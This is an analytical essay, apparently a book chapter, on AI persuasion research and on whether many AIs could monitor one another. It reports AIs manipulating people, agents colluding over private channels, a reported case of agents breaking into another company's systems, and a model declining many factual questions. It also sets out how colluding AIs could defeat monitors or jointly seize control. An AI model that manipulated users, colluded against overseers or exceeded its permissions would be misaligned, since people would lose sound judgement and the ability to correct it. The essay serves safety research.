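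The second way is deliberate. In a world of several AIs, the owner of one can gain by using it to change what other people want, even if they lose more than the owner gains. If an implant maker earns 1 from each customer who becomes ashamed of her natural memory, it has no commercial reason to care that she loses 3. A singleton would have no rivals that could do this, but it could corrupt people's values itself, by accident or on purpose.

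Dai thinks attackers have an advantage. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error, because it is easy to check whether the target has accepted a view or bought a product. A defending AI has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to define the difference. The woman could cut off all contact with other people and their AIs, but then she would also stop learning from them.

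An AI that serves a simple goal has a further advantage over one that serves a person who is unsure what is right. It has a definite set of values to spread and can reject every argument for changing its own, while the AI serving the unsure person has no settled set of values to spread and has to stay open to arguments that might improve the person's views.

Suppose 100 arguments would each change the woman's values if she heard them. On careful reflection she would be glad to have heard 20 of them, and the other 80 are manipulative. Her AI blocks 90% of the manipulative ones and, by mistake, 10% of the good ones. She hears 18 good arguments and 8 manipulative ones, so nearly a third of the changes to her values come from manipulation. An AI with a fixed goal could block all 100 and lose nothing. If attackers produced ten times as many manipulative arguments, she would hear 80 of them, more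 than four for every good one.

The comparison with image classifiers may be too pessimistic. People can reason explicitly, and this has worked fairly well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. A person may also feel confused when an argument reaches a conclusion that seems wrong, and stop to check it. Dai accepts that this gives people some protection, but points out that intuition and reasoning can go wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what she already wants to believe.

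It's also harder to say what would count as a mistake in a person's values. A classifier that calls a cat a toaster is wrong about the cat, but there may be no outside fact for values to match. We could judge a person's values against what they would conclude given plenty of time, good information and honest company. This standard gives meaning to the idea of corrupted values, although two equally careful periods of reflection might lead to different conclusions.

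### How persuasive are today's AIs?

Experiments on persuasion mostly measure political opinions, which are easier to change than someone's whole idea of a good life. The experiments still show how much a conversation with an AI can influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

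| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. Their average shift was then 9.7 points, still about 4 points behind the AI.

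The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it to human speed and limited its messages to about 50 words, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect lies when a larger share of the claims was false. So if an AI persuaded the woman, she could infer little from that about whether it was right.

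In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The stakes were small, and people might resist more when deciding whether to have brain surgery.

Other studies have found weaker effects. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The model was older, though, and it was compared with a professional video rather than a debater typing messages. People's existing commitments also matter. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments in which Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost 4 points towards Donald Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot,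 while Canadians and Poles moved about 10 points towards a candidate they had liked less. The woman probably has no long-held commitment for or against memory implants, so she may be relatively easy to persuade.

The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), about 40% of the effect remained after a month.

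But an adviser can talk to someone again before the effect wears off. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an online essay, makes this point about AI assistants, which only need to persuade people to keep trusting them above other sources. Suppose each conversation moves the woman's opinion by 10 points and 40% of any shift survives each month. One conversation a month would move her opinion by at most about 17 points in total, but one a week could move it by just over 50. This assumes every conversation has the same effect, which is doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as something researchers still need to test.

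*Risks from AI persuasion* also gives a reason for doubt. People who were easy for strangers to manipulate would have done badly throughout human evolution, so there shouldn't be many simple tricks that work on everyone. This argument is more reassuring about strangers than about an assistant that has been useful every day for five years.

### Do opposed AIs cancel each other out?

If one AI can move the woman 13 points towards the implant, perhaps a rival can move her 13 points back. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued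 against.

The people whose belief had risen then learned that the AI had misled them, and talked to a second AI that corrected the first one's false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving them almost 6 points more sceptical than at the start.

This result is encouraging, but the second AI had several advantages. It spoke last, and nobody in the experiment heard the true case before the false one. The researchers had also told people about the deception, and nearly all the theories were false. The woman's critic would have no such announcement, and there may be no fact that settles whether she should value a perfect memory.

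People can also hear both sides at once. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judging claims about unfamiliar science were right 41.3% of the time before an AI debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. A single AI assigned to argue for one answer produced no improvement. Hearing both sides evidently helped people identify the true one, though 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin.

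The COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that debate misled fewer people than a lone AI adviser did, but also corrected fewer. A lone adviser arguing for the truth changed the minds of people who had started out wrong 75% of the time, and one arguing for a falsehood changed the minds of people who had started out right 51% of the time. Debate misled about 12% to 20% of the people who had started out right and corrected 33% to 62% of those who had started out wrong, depending on how confident they were. A person who could tell that her adviser was honest would therefore do better to listen to it alone.

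An extra AI can make manipulation worse if it only looks independent. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one AI tried to persuade a participant while a second AI took part as another listener. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), people changed their attitudes significantly more when they saw the first AI persuade the second. A developer could exploit this by supplying both the adviser and an apparent sceptic that the adviser gradually persuades.

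A second AI could also warn people instead of arguing with the first. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people make decisions, such as which fund to invest in, with help from an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. When it did, people made the choice that served that goal 65.4% of the time. This fell to 30.4% when a second AI watched the conversation and sent the person private warnings, even though the second AI was the weaker model.

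That is some evidence against Dai's view that defence is much harder than attack. But the warnings also made honest AIs 8.6 percentage points less successful at guiding people to a good decision. When people were choosing between two job candidates, the second AI often flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. Dai expects AIs to struggle with this distinction, and it would probably be even harder to draw in a conversation about what makes life worth living. The manipulative AI also hadn't been trained to evade the warnings, as a commercial one might be.

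Training people directly helps a little. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had first role-played a language model being trained were less easily persuaded by AI. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower, which would reduce a persuasion rate of 50% to about 37%. The result was barely statistically significant.

### Leaving the competition to AIs

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, has proposed a way to protect people's thinking from competition. He calls thinking about what to want, learning and settling disagreements "deliberation". Competition interferes with it by pushing people to adopt whatever ideas and abilities win. Stopping competition until everyone has finished thinking would mean halting economic growth as well as wars, so he suggests separating the two instead:

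1. Each person or group hands over competition to an AI that serves it faithfully.
2. The AI gathers resources that would be useful for almost any purpose, such as money and computing power.
3. It also keeps its people safe and shields them from the effects of the competition.
4. Meanwhile, the people decide at their own pace what they want and who they want to become.
5. They then tell the AI how to use what it has gathered.

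If this worked, it would remove most of the competitive pressure to upgrade. Christiano wants people to modify their own minds slowly and piece by piece, with a lot of discussion, even when they could become much cleverer at once. He imagined people having ten years or more to do this, perhaps a generation, but later conceded that this might be unrealistic.

The proposal depends on the assumption that people with aligned AIs could copy any strategy an equally capable misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the future. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. If those people start with 90% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 90% of the influence, and they can decide later what to do with it.

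This could fail in several ways. Aligned AIs might be less capable because making them safe takes extra time. People need food and breathable air, so a rival that needs neither can make threats that they can't make in return. An AI that is still waiting to hear what its people want would also be at a disadvantage in any merger.

Persuasion is the most awkward case. If a rival's AI changed the woman's values, hers could do the same to the rival's supporters, which might restore the balance of power. But both groups would then have the wrong values, and nobody would be left to deliberate as they had intended. Christiano doesn't think alignment solves this, and he isn't sure there is any clean solution.

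He suggests that groups could deliberate separately for a long time, or agree early on not to manipulate each other. But a group might turn hostile while separated, and the others could then no longer negotiate with it in good faith. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes an extreme form of separation, in which people are so afraid of rival AIs that they let themselves and their children hear only their own ideology. The essay rates AI persuasion as a whole as perhaps a tenth as serious as standard alignment failures, which is still serious enough to work on.

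### How much could people lose by thinking badly?

In a discussion of the proposal, Dai asked how much of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate well. His own guess was "easily >50%". Christiano guessed that people would lose about 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones. He thought competition might halve the loss from easy failures but would do little to reduce the loss from hard ones.

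These are guesses, and much of the difference depends on whether people eventually abandon bad ideas. Suppose every community holds one ruinous belief. Each decade, a community has an 18% chance of dropping the belief and a 2% chance of making it permanent, perhaps by ordering its AIs to enforce it. Eventually, 10% of communities are stuck with their belief. If both chances are 10%, half are stuck. Christiano sees this kind of lock-in as the main cause of the easy failures, and he would consider restricting some of the binding commitments that AI makes possible.

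Dai also doubts that people would deliberate well without competition. In his view, the habits of argument from the European Enlightenment spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or catch up in living standards. Without such pressure, standards of reasoning might drift as clothing fashions do. He adds that people often argue to gain status by looking clever or loyal. If AIs did all the competing, it isn't clear what would motivate people to argue carefully.

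Christiano partly agrees. Competition currently limits the influence of communities that reason very badly, and he finds losing that check a bit scary. But he sees little evidence that societies with secure property and a high standard of living get permanently worse at thinking, and notes that violence and insecure property played a large part in many historical declines. Dai replies with examples of what he considers severe decline today, but accepts that nobody can directly observe whether it will be permanent.

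However, competition is a better safeguard against factual errors about an implant than against bad influence on the values people use to decide whether to have one. A company that misjudges infection rates may lose customers, but one that persuades its customers to want the wrong things may do very well.

### When an upgrade changes the judge

An implant could alter a person's values more directly than any conversation, so her approval afterwards may be very weak evidence that it suits her. Suppose an implant suits 30% of patients, and 95% of those say a year later that they are glad they had it. If only 10% of the other patients say the same, there is an 80% chance that the implant suits a patient who says she is glad. But if the implant makes 80% of the others approve of it too, that chance is only 34%, barely higher than the 30% before she said anything.

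Her disapproval beforehand isn't decisive either. Someone with a strong prejudice might object to an upgrade that would weaken it, and be right to feel grateful later. A reasonable test has to use some judgement that the upgrade hasn't affected, without treating every change as damage.

With **prior consent**, the woman decides in advance which changes she would accept. Before she talks to any adviser, she could write down what she isn't willing to lose, such as her attachment to her family. She might still fail to imagine what a change would be like. Making the changes in small steps doesn't fully solve this, because ten upgrades that each preserved 93% of what she cared about would together preserve less than half of it, even if she consented to each one.

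A single adviser that was honest and careful could give her the clearest account of what would change. A dishonest one could spend months influencing her values before asking for her consent. A waiting period would weaken the effect of one persuasive conversation, but not of an adviser she spoke to every day. If she had rival advisers, one could point out a change that another had left out. But they could also compete to influence what she wrote on her list, and they might all fail to mention a change that they all considered an improvement.

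If the upgrade is reversible, she can judge it both while using it and after removing it. She could use it for a few months, remove it, wait a few weeks and then decide whether she wants it back. If she wanted it only while it was working, that would be a warning. The test could still mislead her, because something like withdrawal might make her want it back, and her brain might keep some of the changes after the device was gone.

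A lone adviser that favoured the implant could talk her out of removal whenever she considered it, and a singleton could forbid removal. Rival developers would have a reason to help her give up a competitor's device, but each would also have a reason to make its own hard to give up. Before she agreed to the implant, she would need a right to have it removed and someone to carry out the removal.

**The judgement of people who haven't been upgraded** avoids the most direct source of bias. Friends who knew someone before her upgrade could say whether she had become colder or lost interest in things she used to love. But they might not understand a real improvement, just as a child may not see why an adult enjoys a difficult book. A panel is probably better than one friend. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, groups of people who debated and then took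 a weighted vote raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Those were questions of fact, and a panel might do worse at recognising a good life.

If the whole panel relied on the same AI as she did, that AI could have changed all their values in the same direction, even if none of them had an implant. A panel whose members used rival AIs would be more independent, unless those AIs had all learned the same values. The panel would also get harder to assemble as more people got implants to keep up with their colleagues, so somebody would have to make it feasible for a few to go without.

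## Can AIs keep watch on one another for us?

A panel of people without implants might notice that a friend had become colder since her operation, but they would find it much harder to spot that her AI adviser had misread a brain scan, or that two advisers had agreed to keep quiet about a risk. Another AI might catch these problems. So perhaps people don't need one AI they can trust completely, as long as they have several that will expose one another.

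### Checks and balances for machines

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave the best-known version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) and returned to it in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He had discussed it in about 1990 with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who urged him to publish it.

Drexler thinks people could get trustworthy answers from a group of untrustworthy superintelligent systems if the systems criticised one another's work and didn't collude against the people they serve. Many researchers assume instead that nobody can safely use superintelligent systems until somebody works out how to align them.

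He would also avoid giving a whole job to one system. Suppose a health service wants a safer memory implant. Under his plan, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Several AIs compete to propose designs and to find faults in one another's proposals.
2. People choose a design, with advice from AIs that compete to point out problems.
3. Specialised AIs each carry out a limited task, such as testing the electrodes, to a budget and a deadline.
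4. Separate AIs monitor the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

Large human organisations already divide work in this way, and Drexler expects them to move towards his plan as they adopt AI.

With several AIs, people can use one to check another. If one puts an implant's complication rate at 1%, another can reanalyse the trial data. If one starts falsifying records, another can report it. People can also replace a system that fails. A hospital that depends on a single AI would hesitate to switch it off, because it might have to close its wards. If it had a rival system ready, it could switch the first one off the same day.

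Having several AIs also makes it more likely that at least one is well aligned. If each of four AIs independently has a 40% chance of being well aligned, there is an 87% chance that at least one is. But there is also a 97% chance that at least one isn't, and people won't know which is which. People benefit only if the well-aligned AIs can expose the others.

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam supports a world of many AIs on broader grounds. In *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026), an interview he republished, he says he would love to see the whole AI community "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". Naam, whose family left the Egyptian dictatorship when he was three, thinks concentrated power is a greater danger than widespread access. He compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI wanted to control in 1501. He also argues that wide access lets defenders secure their own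 systems, although he expects more successful cyberattacks in the near term because attackers adapt faster.

Naam's historical examples show that people can use information technology to resist a central authority. They are weaker evidence about whether AIs would expose one another, because AIs might make agreements among themselves, which printing presses could not do. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction, as many supporters of tighter control do.

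### How large a reward would it take?

Suppose ten AIs monitor an implant trial, and together they could gain 100 by hiding its complications. The gain might be computing power, or anything else they want. If they split it equally, each gets 10. An AI that reports the others loses its share, so a reward above 10 should tempt it to report them. In general, the condition is:

reward for reporting > joint gain ÷ number of colluders

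With only two colluders, each share is 50, so the reward has to be above 50. Breaking up a large conspiracy therefore takes a smaller reward than breaking up a small one, provided a single report is enough to ruin the plan.

Larger groups are also more likely to include an AI that reports for some other reason. If each of ten AIs independently has a 10% chance of reporting, there is about a 35% chance that the secret is kept. With fifty AIs, the chance is about 0.5%.

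The reward may need to be much larger in practice. If people believe only half of all reports and pay only for those, the reward has to be above 20 for the ten AIs. If the collusion pays each AI 10 every month and would otherwise last two years, an AI that reports it gives up 240. The others might also refuse to work with it afterwards. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, warn that when agents expect to keep dealing with one another, these future losses can outweigh a single reward.

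### Copies and shared goals

The condition assumes that each AI cares about its own share, but ten copies of one model might not. If they all want the same thing, each may count the whole gain of 100 as its own. The reward then has to be above 100 and serve their common goal.

Copies might also protect one another out of self-interest. If each of ten copies knows that the others will reason exactly as it does, none can expect to be the only one to report. If all ten report and split the reward, each gets a tenth of it, and if none reports, each gets 10. Reporting is better only if the reward is above 100. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of reasoning, which the writer Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, as a way for similar AIs to avoid conflict, but here it would help them collude.

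Adding more copies wouldn't help much either. If copies always make the same choice and there is a 10% chance they report, there is a 90% chance the secret will be kept, whether there are ten copies or fifty.

Critics of Drexler's plan also doubt that AIs need to be copies to collude. If twenty systems much cleverer than people would all gain by cooperating, they may find a way to do it that people haven't thought of. They might predict one another's choices, or make agreements by reading one another's code.

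Giving AIs different goals might not be enough to stop them from colluding. Suppose two AIs want to use the world's resources for different purposes. Each values having control at 100, being ruled by the other at 0 and continuing to work under human supervision at 20. They could seize control together and toss a coin for it, which would have an expected value of 50 for each. A deal like this is impossible only if their goals are exactly opposed, meaning that whatever one gains the other loses.

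Under this plan, the AI that lost the toss would want to break the agreement, so the two would face the commitment problem. Even suggesting the plan would be dangerous, because people would probably stop using any AI they caught plotting against them. With twenty AIs, any of the other nineteen could report the one that suggested it. Nobody has proved that very capable AIs would always overcome these obstacles, or that people could always make the obstacles large enough to stop them.

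Getting AIs to monitor each other is probably hardest when two of them are in an open-ended conversation, because each has only one possible informer and can negotiate with it directly. A large group of AIs with separate tasks is more promising.

### Making the systems different

Drexler's answer is to design the group so that collusion is difficult. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints his list of six conditions that matter:

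| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | There are few | There are many |
| Effect of a defector | The others can carry on | The plan fails unless everyone takes part |
| Similarity | They share histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Communication | Any AI can contact any other | Each AI has a few limited channels |
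| Repetition | They deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
| Common knowledge | They all know these circumstances, and know that the others do | They lack this shared knowledge |

He argues that sensible engineering often makes collusion harder anyway. Developers get better answers by using varied critics, and more consistent results from a fixed model that answers each question with no memory of the last one. It's also natural to give each system only the information it needs.

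In the implant trial, one AI could read the brain scans without knowing which company made the device. Another could check the first one's calculations, and a third could earn points for each mistake it found in either one's work. If none of them knew which other systems were checking the data, they would have trouble even starting to negotiate.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when their algorithms were more varied.

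But it may be hard to make real AIs different enough from one another, since the leading models already make many of the same mistakes. Two AIs with the same blind spot could both miss a complication without colluding.

Keeping AIs apart can also make them less useful. The woman's adviser can help her more if it remembers her history and can talk to the AIs at her hospital and her insurer, but memory and free communication also make collusion easier. Drexler made his argument about systems that answer questions. It's harder to apply to agents that work on a task for weeks and have to coordinate with other agents to finish it.

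### What groups of AIs already do

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of AIs into three kinds, according to what the AIs want and whether people want them to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination** happens when AIs with the same goal fail to work together. In one driving simulation, a model trained on American rules for emergency vehicles and a model trained on Indian rules failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 attempts. Models without this special training failed in only 2 of 40.
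- **Conflict** happens when AIs with different goals fail to cooperate and everybody could have done better. In a test involving fishing, grazing and pollution, even the most advanced models kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.
- **Collusion** happens when AIs cooperate although people need them to compete.

AIs that monitor one another could fail in any of these ways. Two monitors would be miscoordinating if each left a fault for the other to report. Rival monitors might spend their time making false accusations. A remedy for one problem can worsen another, because AIs that understand one another better should find it easier to let an ambulance through, but also easier to collude.

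The clearest real-world evidence of collusion comes from petrol prices in Germany, where stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about 2 cents. We would expect the larger effect in two-station markets if small groups collude more easily. But the figures don't show how the algorithms reached these prices, and better forecasts of demand could also raise margins.

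Algorithms can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose two stations each earn 10 a day at high prices. A station that undercuts the other earns 16 on the first day, but its rival then cuts prices, and both earn 4 a day from then on. Over ten days, a station earns 16 + 9 × 4 = 52 if it undercuts and 100 if both keep their prices high. An algorithm can learn by trial and error that keeping the price high earns more. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, which Idowu and colleagues describe, simple pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price even though nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't communicate.

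Two AIs that monitor each other may learn to ignore each other's small faults if each loses points when the other reports it and every report leads to one in return. Adding a third monitor with no faults of its own to hide would make this harder.

Recent experiments have looked for collusion between language models on shared tasks. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents jobs such as dividing up software tasks or transferring hospital patients. They measured collusion partly by how far the whole group's score fell. If a group would normally score 100 but scored 85 when two members coordinated separately from the rest, the loss would be 15.

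They also gave two of the agents a private channel, without suggesting that the agents misuse it. Most of the 19 models they tested showed some tendency to collude. Some of this was mild, as when one agent privately claimed a task that suited it and asked the other not to duplicate its work. The researchers also found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but often did something else. A monitor that read only the agents' messages could therefore raise a false alarm, and one that watched only their actions could miss a plan that had failed this time.

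The private channels were part of the experiment, so the results don't show how often agents would create their own. But in July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into another company's systems during an evaluation. This is evidence that agents from one developer can act together towards a goal nobody gave them.

### Borrowing from competition law

Governments have spent decades trying to stop companies from colluding. Idowu and colleagues sort their methods into five groups and suggest how each could apply to AI:

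| Method | Human example | Version for AI | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices | Lower scores, fewer tools or exclusion | A developer can release a slightly altered model under a new name |
| Leniency for those who report | One truck maker, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel | The first agent to report avoids punishment | Agents may make false reports |
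| Monitoring | Regulators search electricity bids for suspicious patterns | Activity logs, monitoring agents and random audits | Similar training can look like coordination |
| Market design | Bidders submit sealed offers | One-off decisions and restricted messages | The same limits can prevent useful cooperation |
| Governance | Outside monitors attend meetings where officials compare bids | Independent audits, gradual release and an off switch | There may be too many interactions for people to review |

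Sanctions can make a reward for reporting much more effective. Suppose two AIs would gain 50 each by colluding, but an AI loses 60 if the other reports it. If an AI thinks it has a 30% chance of being reported, colluding is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 60 = 17. A reward of 20 is then enough to make it report first. Without the sanction, the reward had to be above 50. Since each AI knows the other can do this calculation, both should expect a report to be more likely than 30%.

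In a simulation that Idowu and colleagues cite, researchers penalised pricing programs for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and almost disappeared when the penalty was large. But the market was simple, with only one number to watch. It would be much harder to write a penalty for an AI that had left an inconvenient result out of a medical report.

Leniency works on companies partly because their managers know they are breaking the law. An AI might have learned to collude without representing its behavior as collusion, in which case it would have nothing to confess. If the reward is generous, AIs might also take turns colluding and reporting one another to collect it.

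Monitors may raise so many false alarms that people start to ignore them. Suppose 1% of exchanges between AIs involve collusion, and a monitor flags 90% of those but also 5% of the innocent ones. Only about 15% of its flags would be correct. Idowu and colleagues point out that nobody may know what honest competition looks like in new uses of AI, so it might be unclear even afterwards which flags were right.

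### Developers testing one another's models

AI developers have already tried checking one another's work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was about as well aligned as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them but made more mistakes.

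Rivals are in some ways ideal testers, because they have the expertise and a commercial reason to look for faults. But two companies that test each other every year might each go easy on the other to avoid a harsh report in return. The companies also tested finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a misaligned model could already have done harm inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor.

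In September 2026, both companies pledged to let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR on 15 October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR's six people have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged conversations or, generally, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can remove material only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

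Anthropic says evaluators should be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they assess or depending on it financially. Its arrangement with the consultancy Accenture looks less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators said in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

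OpenAI's four assessments, which began with its agreements in November, each cover a smaller area. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes them as a pilot, and Mowshowitz sets out their scope and limits:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
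| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, especially during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | A broader assessment of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

Some of this access is substantial. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell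 OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that there are no agreed standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The restriction on employees matters because staff often know which questions an outsider should ask. An employee who notices a problem may also be less willing to mention it if the company will hear about the conversation first. Apollo at least has the right to explain publicly what it couldn't check, which its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes as essential to the agreement. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers an evaluator's main job.

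### Who checks the watchers?

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on an assessment, partly to find out how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Somebody could then ask who checks Transluce. The chain of checks has to end with something people can judge for themselves, and such judgments get harder as AIs become more capable.

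The number of exchanges is one obstacle. At the error rates in the earlier monitoring example, a system with a million exchanges a day would produce 58,500 flags. If each person could review 20 flags a day, reviewing them all would take almost 3,000 people. AIs could sort the flags first, but people would then depend on those AIs.

People may also not understand what they are reviewing. If one AI says that another has hidden a flaw in an implant's design, and the accused AI gives a plausible technical defence, a reviewer who can't follow either argument may side with the majority of the other AIs. That would be a poor check if those AIs were colluding or had all learned the same mistake.

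People can test AI monitors by planting faults for them to find. Suppose a hospital adds 100 faults to its records, and each of two monitors misses 10. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same fault only about once. If they both miss the same eight, the second monitor adds very little. The test is unreliable if the monitors can tell planted faults from real ones, and people can only plant faults that they understand.

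People can check some answers without understanding how an AI found them. For example, an AI might search for a mathematical proof that an implant's software can never exceed a safe level of stimulation. However clever the search, a short program written by people could verify the proof step by step. If the AI were dishonest or incompetent, the worst result would be no valid proof. People would still have to choose the safe level, describe the device accurately and trust the verifying program. The proof also couldn't show that the woman would be happier with the implant.

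Even excellent checks at the leading laboratories would miss most of the world's AIs. In a paper published in October 2026, RAND argues that rules for a few leading developers cannot deal with the open-weight models and millions of agents already in use, which it describes as largely uncontrolled. These systems are easy to copy and modify, and they spread faster than governments can track them. RAND also claims that by coordinating, they achieve things no single model can, and it calls the result a distributed superintelligence that already exists. That seems a loose use of the word, since many agents can be powerful without outperforming people in virtually every field. But RAND is right that agents that look harmless could be dangerous in combination, and testing one model at a time wouldn't reveal this.

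The woman's adviser could easily be one of these systems. A clinic might download an open-weight model, train it further on the clinic's sales material and offer it to patients. Neither METR's team at Anthropic nor anyone at OpenAI would see it. She could still ask a different AI to check its advice, but only if she knew it needed checking.

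## Would people keep any power among many AIs?

An AI that monitors other AIs protects people only if that is its goal, or the goal of someone with power over it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to have such an ally in a world of many AIs. In their example, each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeats all the rest, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned, but if a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be.

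If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, people have a 10% chance of an ally with one AI and about a 65% chance of at least one ally with ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people might have some influence even if most of the AIs were misaligned, much as small states do by joining coalitions. They tentatively conclude that a multipolar world is safer.

### How many allies would people need?

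The 65% figure holds only if the ten AIs' chances of being aligned are independent, but developers share data and training methods, so their AIs could go wrong together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone's methods basically work, in which case each AI has an 82% chance of being aligned. Otherwise, each has a 2% chance. Any one AI still has a 10% chance of being aligned overall, but the chance of at least one ally among ten falls to about 26%. If all ten always turned out the same way, that chance would be 10%, the same as with a single winner.

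One ally may also be too few. With independent chances, the odds get worse quickly as people need more of them:

| Aligned AIs that people need | Chance of having them among ten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |

If people need three allies, they have better odds with a single winner. A larger population makes the result more predictable, but not necessarily better. Among a thousand independent AIs, the number of aligned ones will almost certainly be close to a hundred, which is plenty if 5% is enough to protect people but far too few if it takes 20%. The share needed probably depends on the offence-defence balance. An AI with a tenth of the world's resources might protect people from cyberattacks if defence is easy, but not from nine others that could each release a pathogen.

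Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity might also become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AIs, and that a single gamble could be safer if such wars were likely enough. On the most favourable figures, where the chances are independent and one ally is enough, wars would have to ruin people about 85% of the time to cancel the advantage of having ten AIs. If the chance of an ally is only 26%, that figure falls to about 62%.

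A small state usually brings something to a coalition, such as a port, soldiers or a vote. It isn't obvious what people would bring to a coalition of superintelligent AIs, which weakens the comparison between people and small states.

### What people had before, and what they could bargain for

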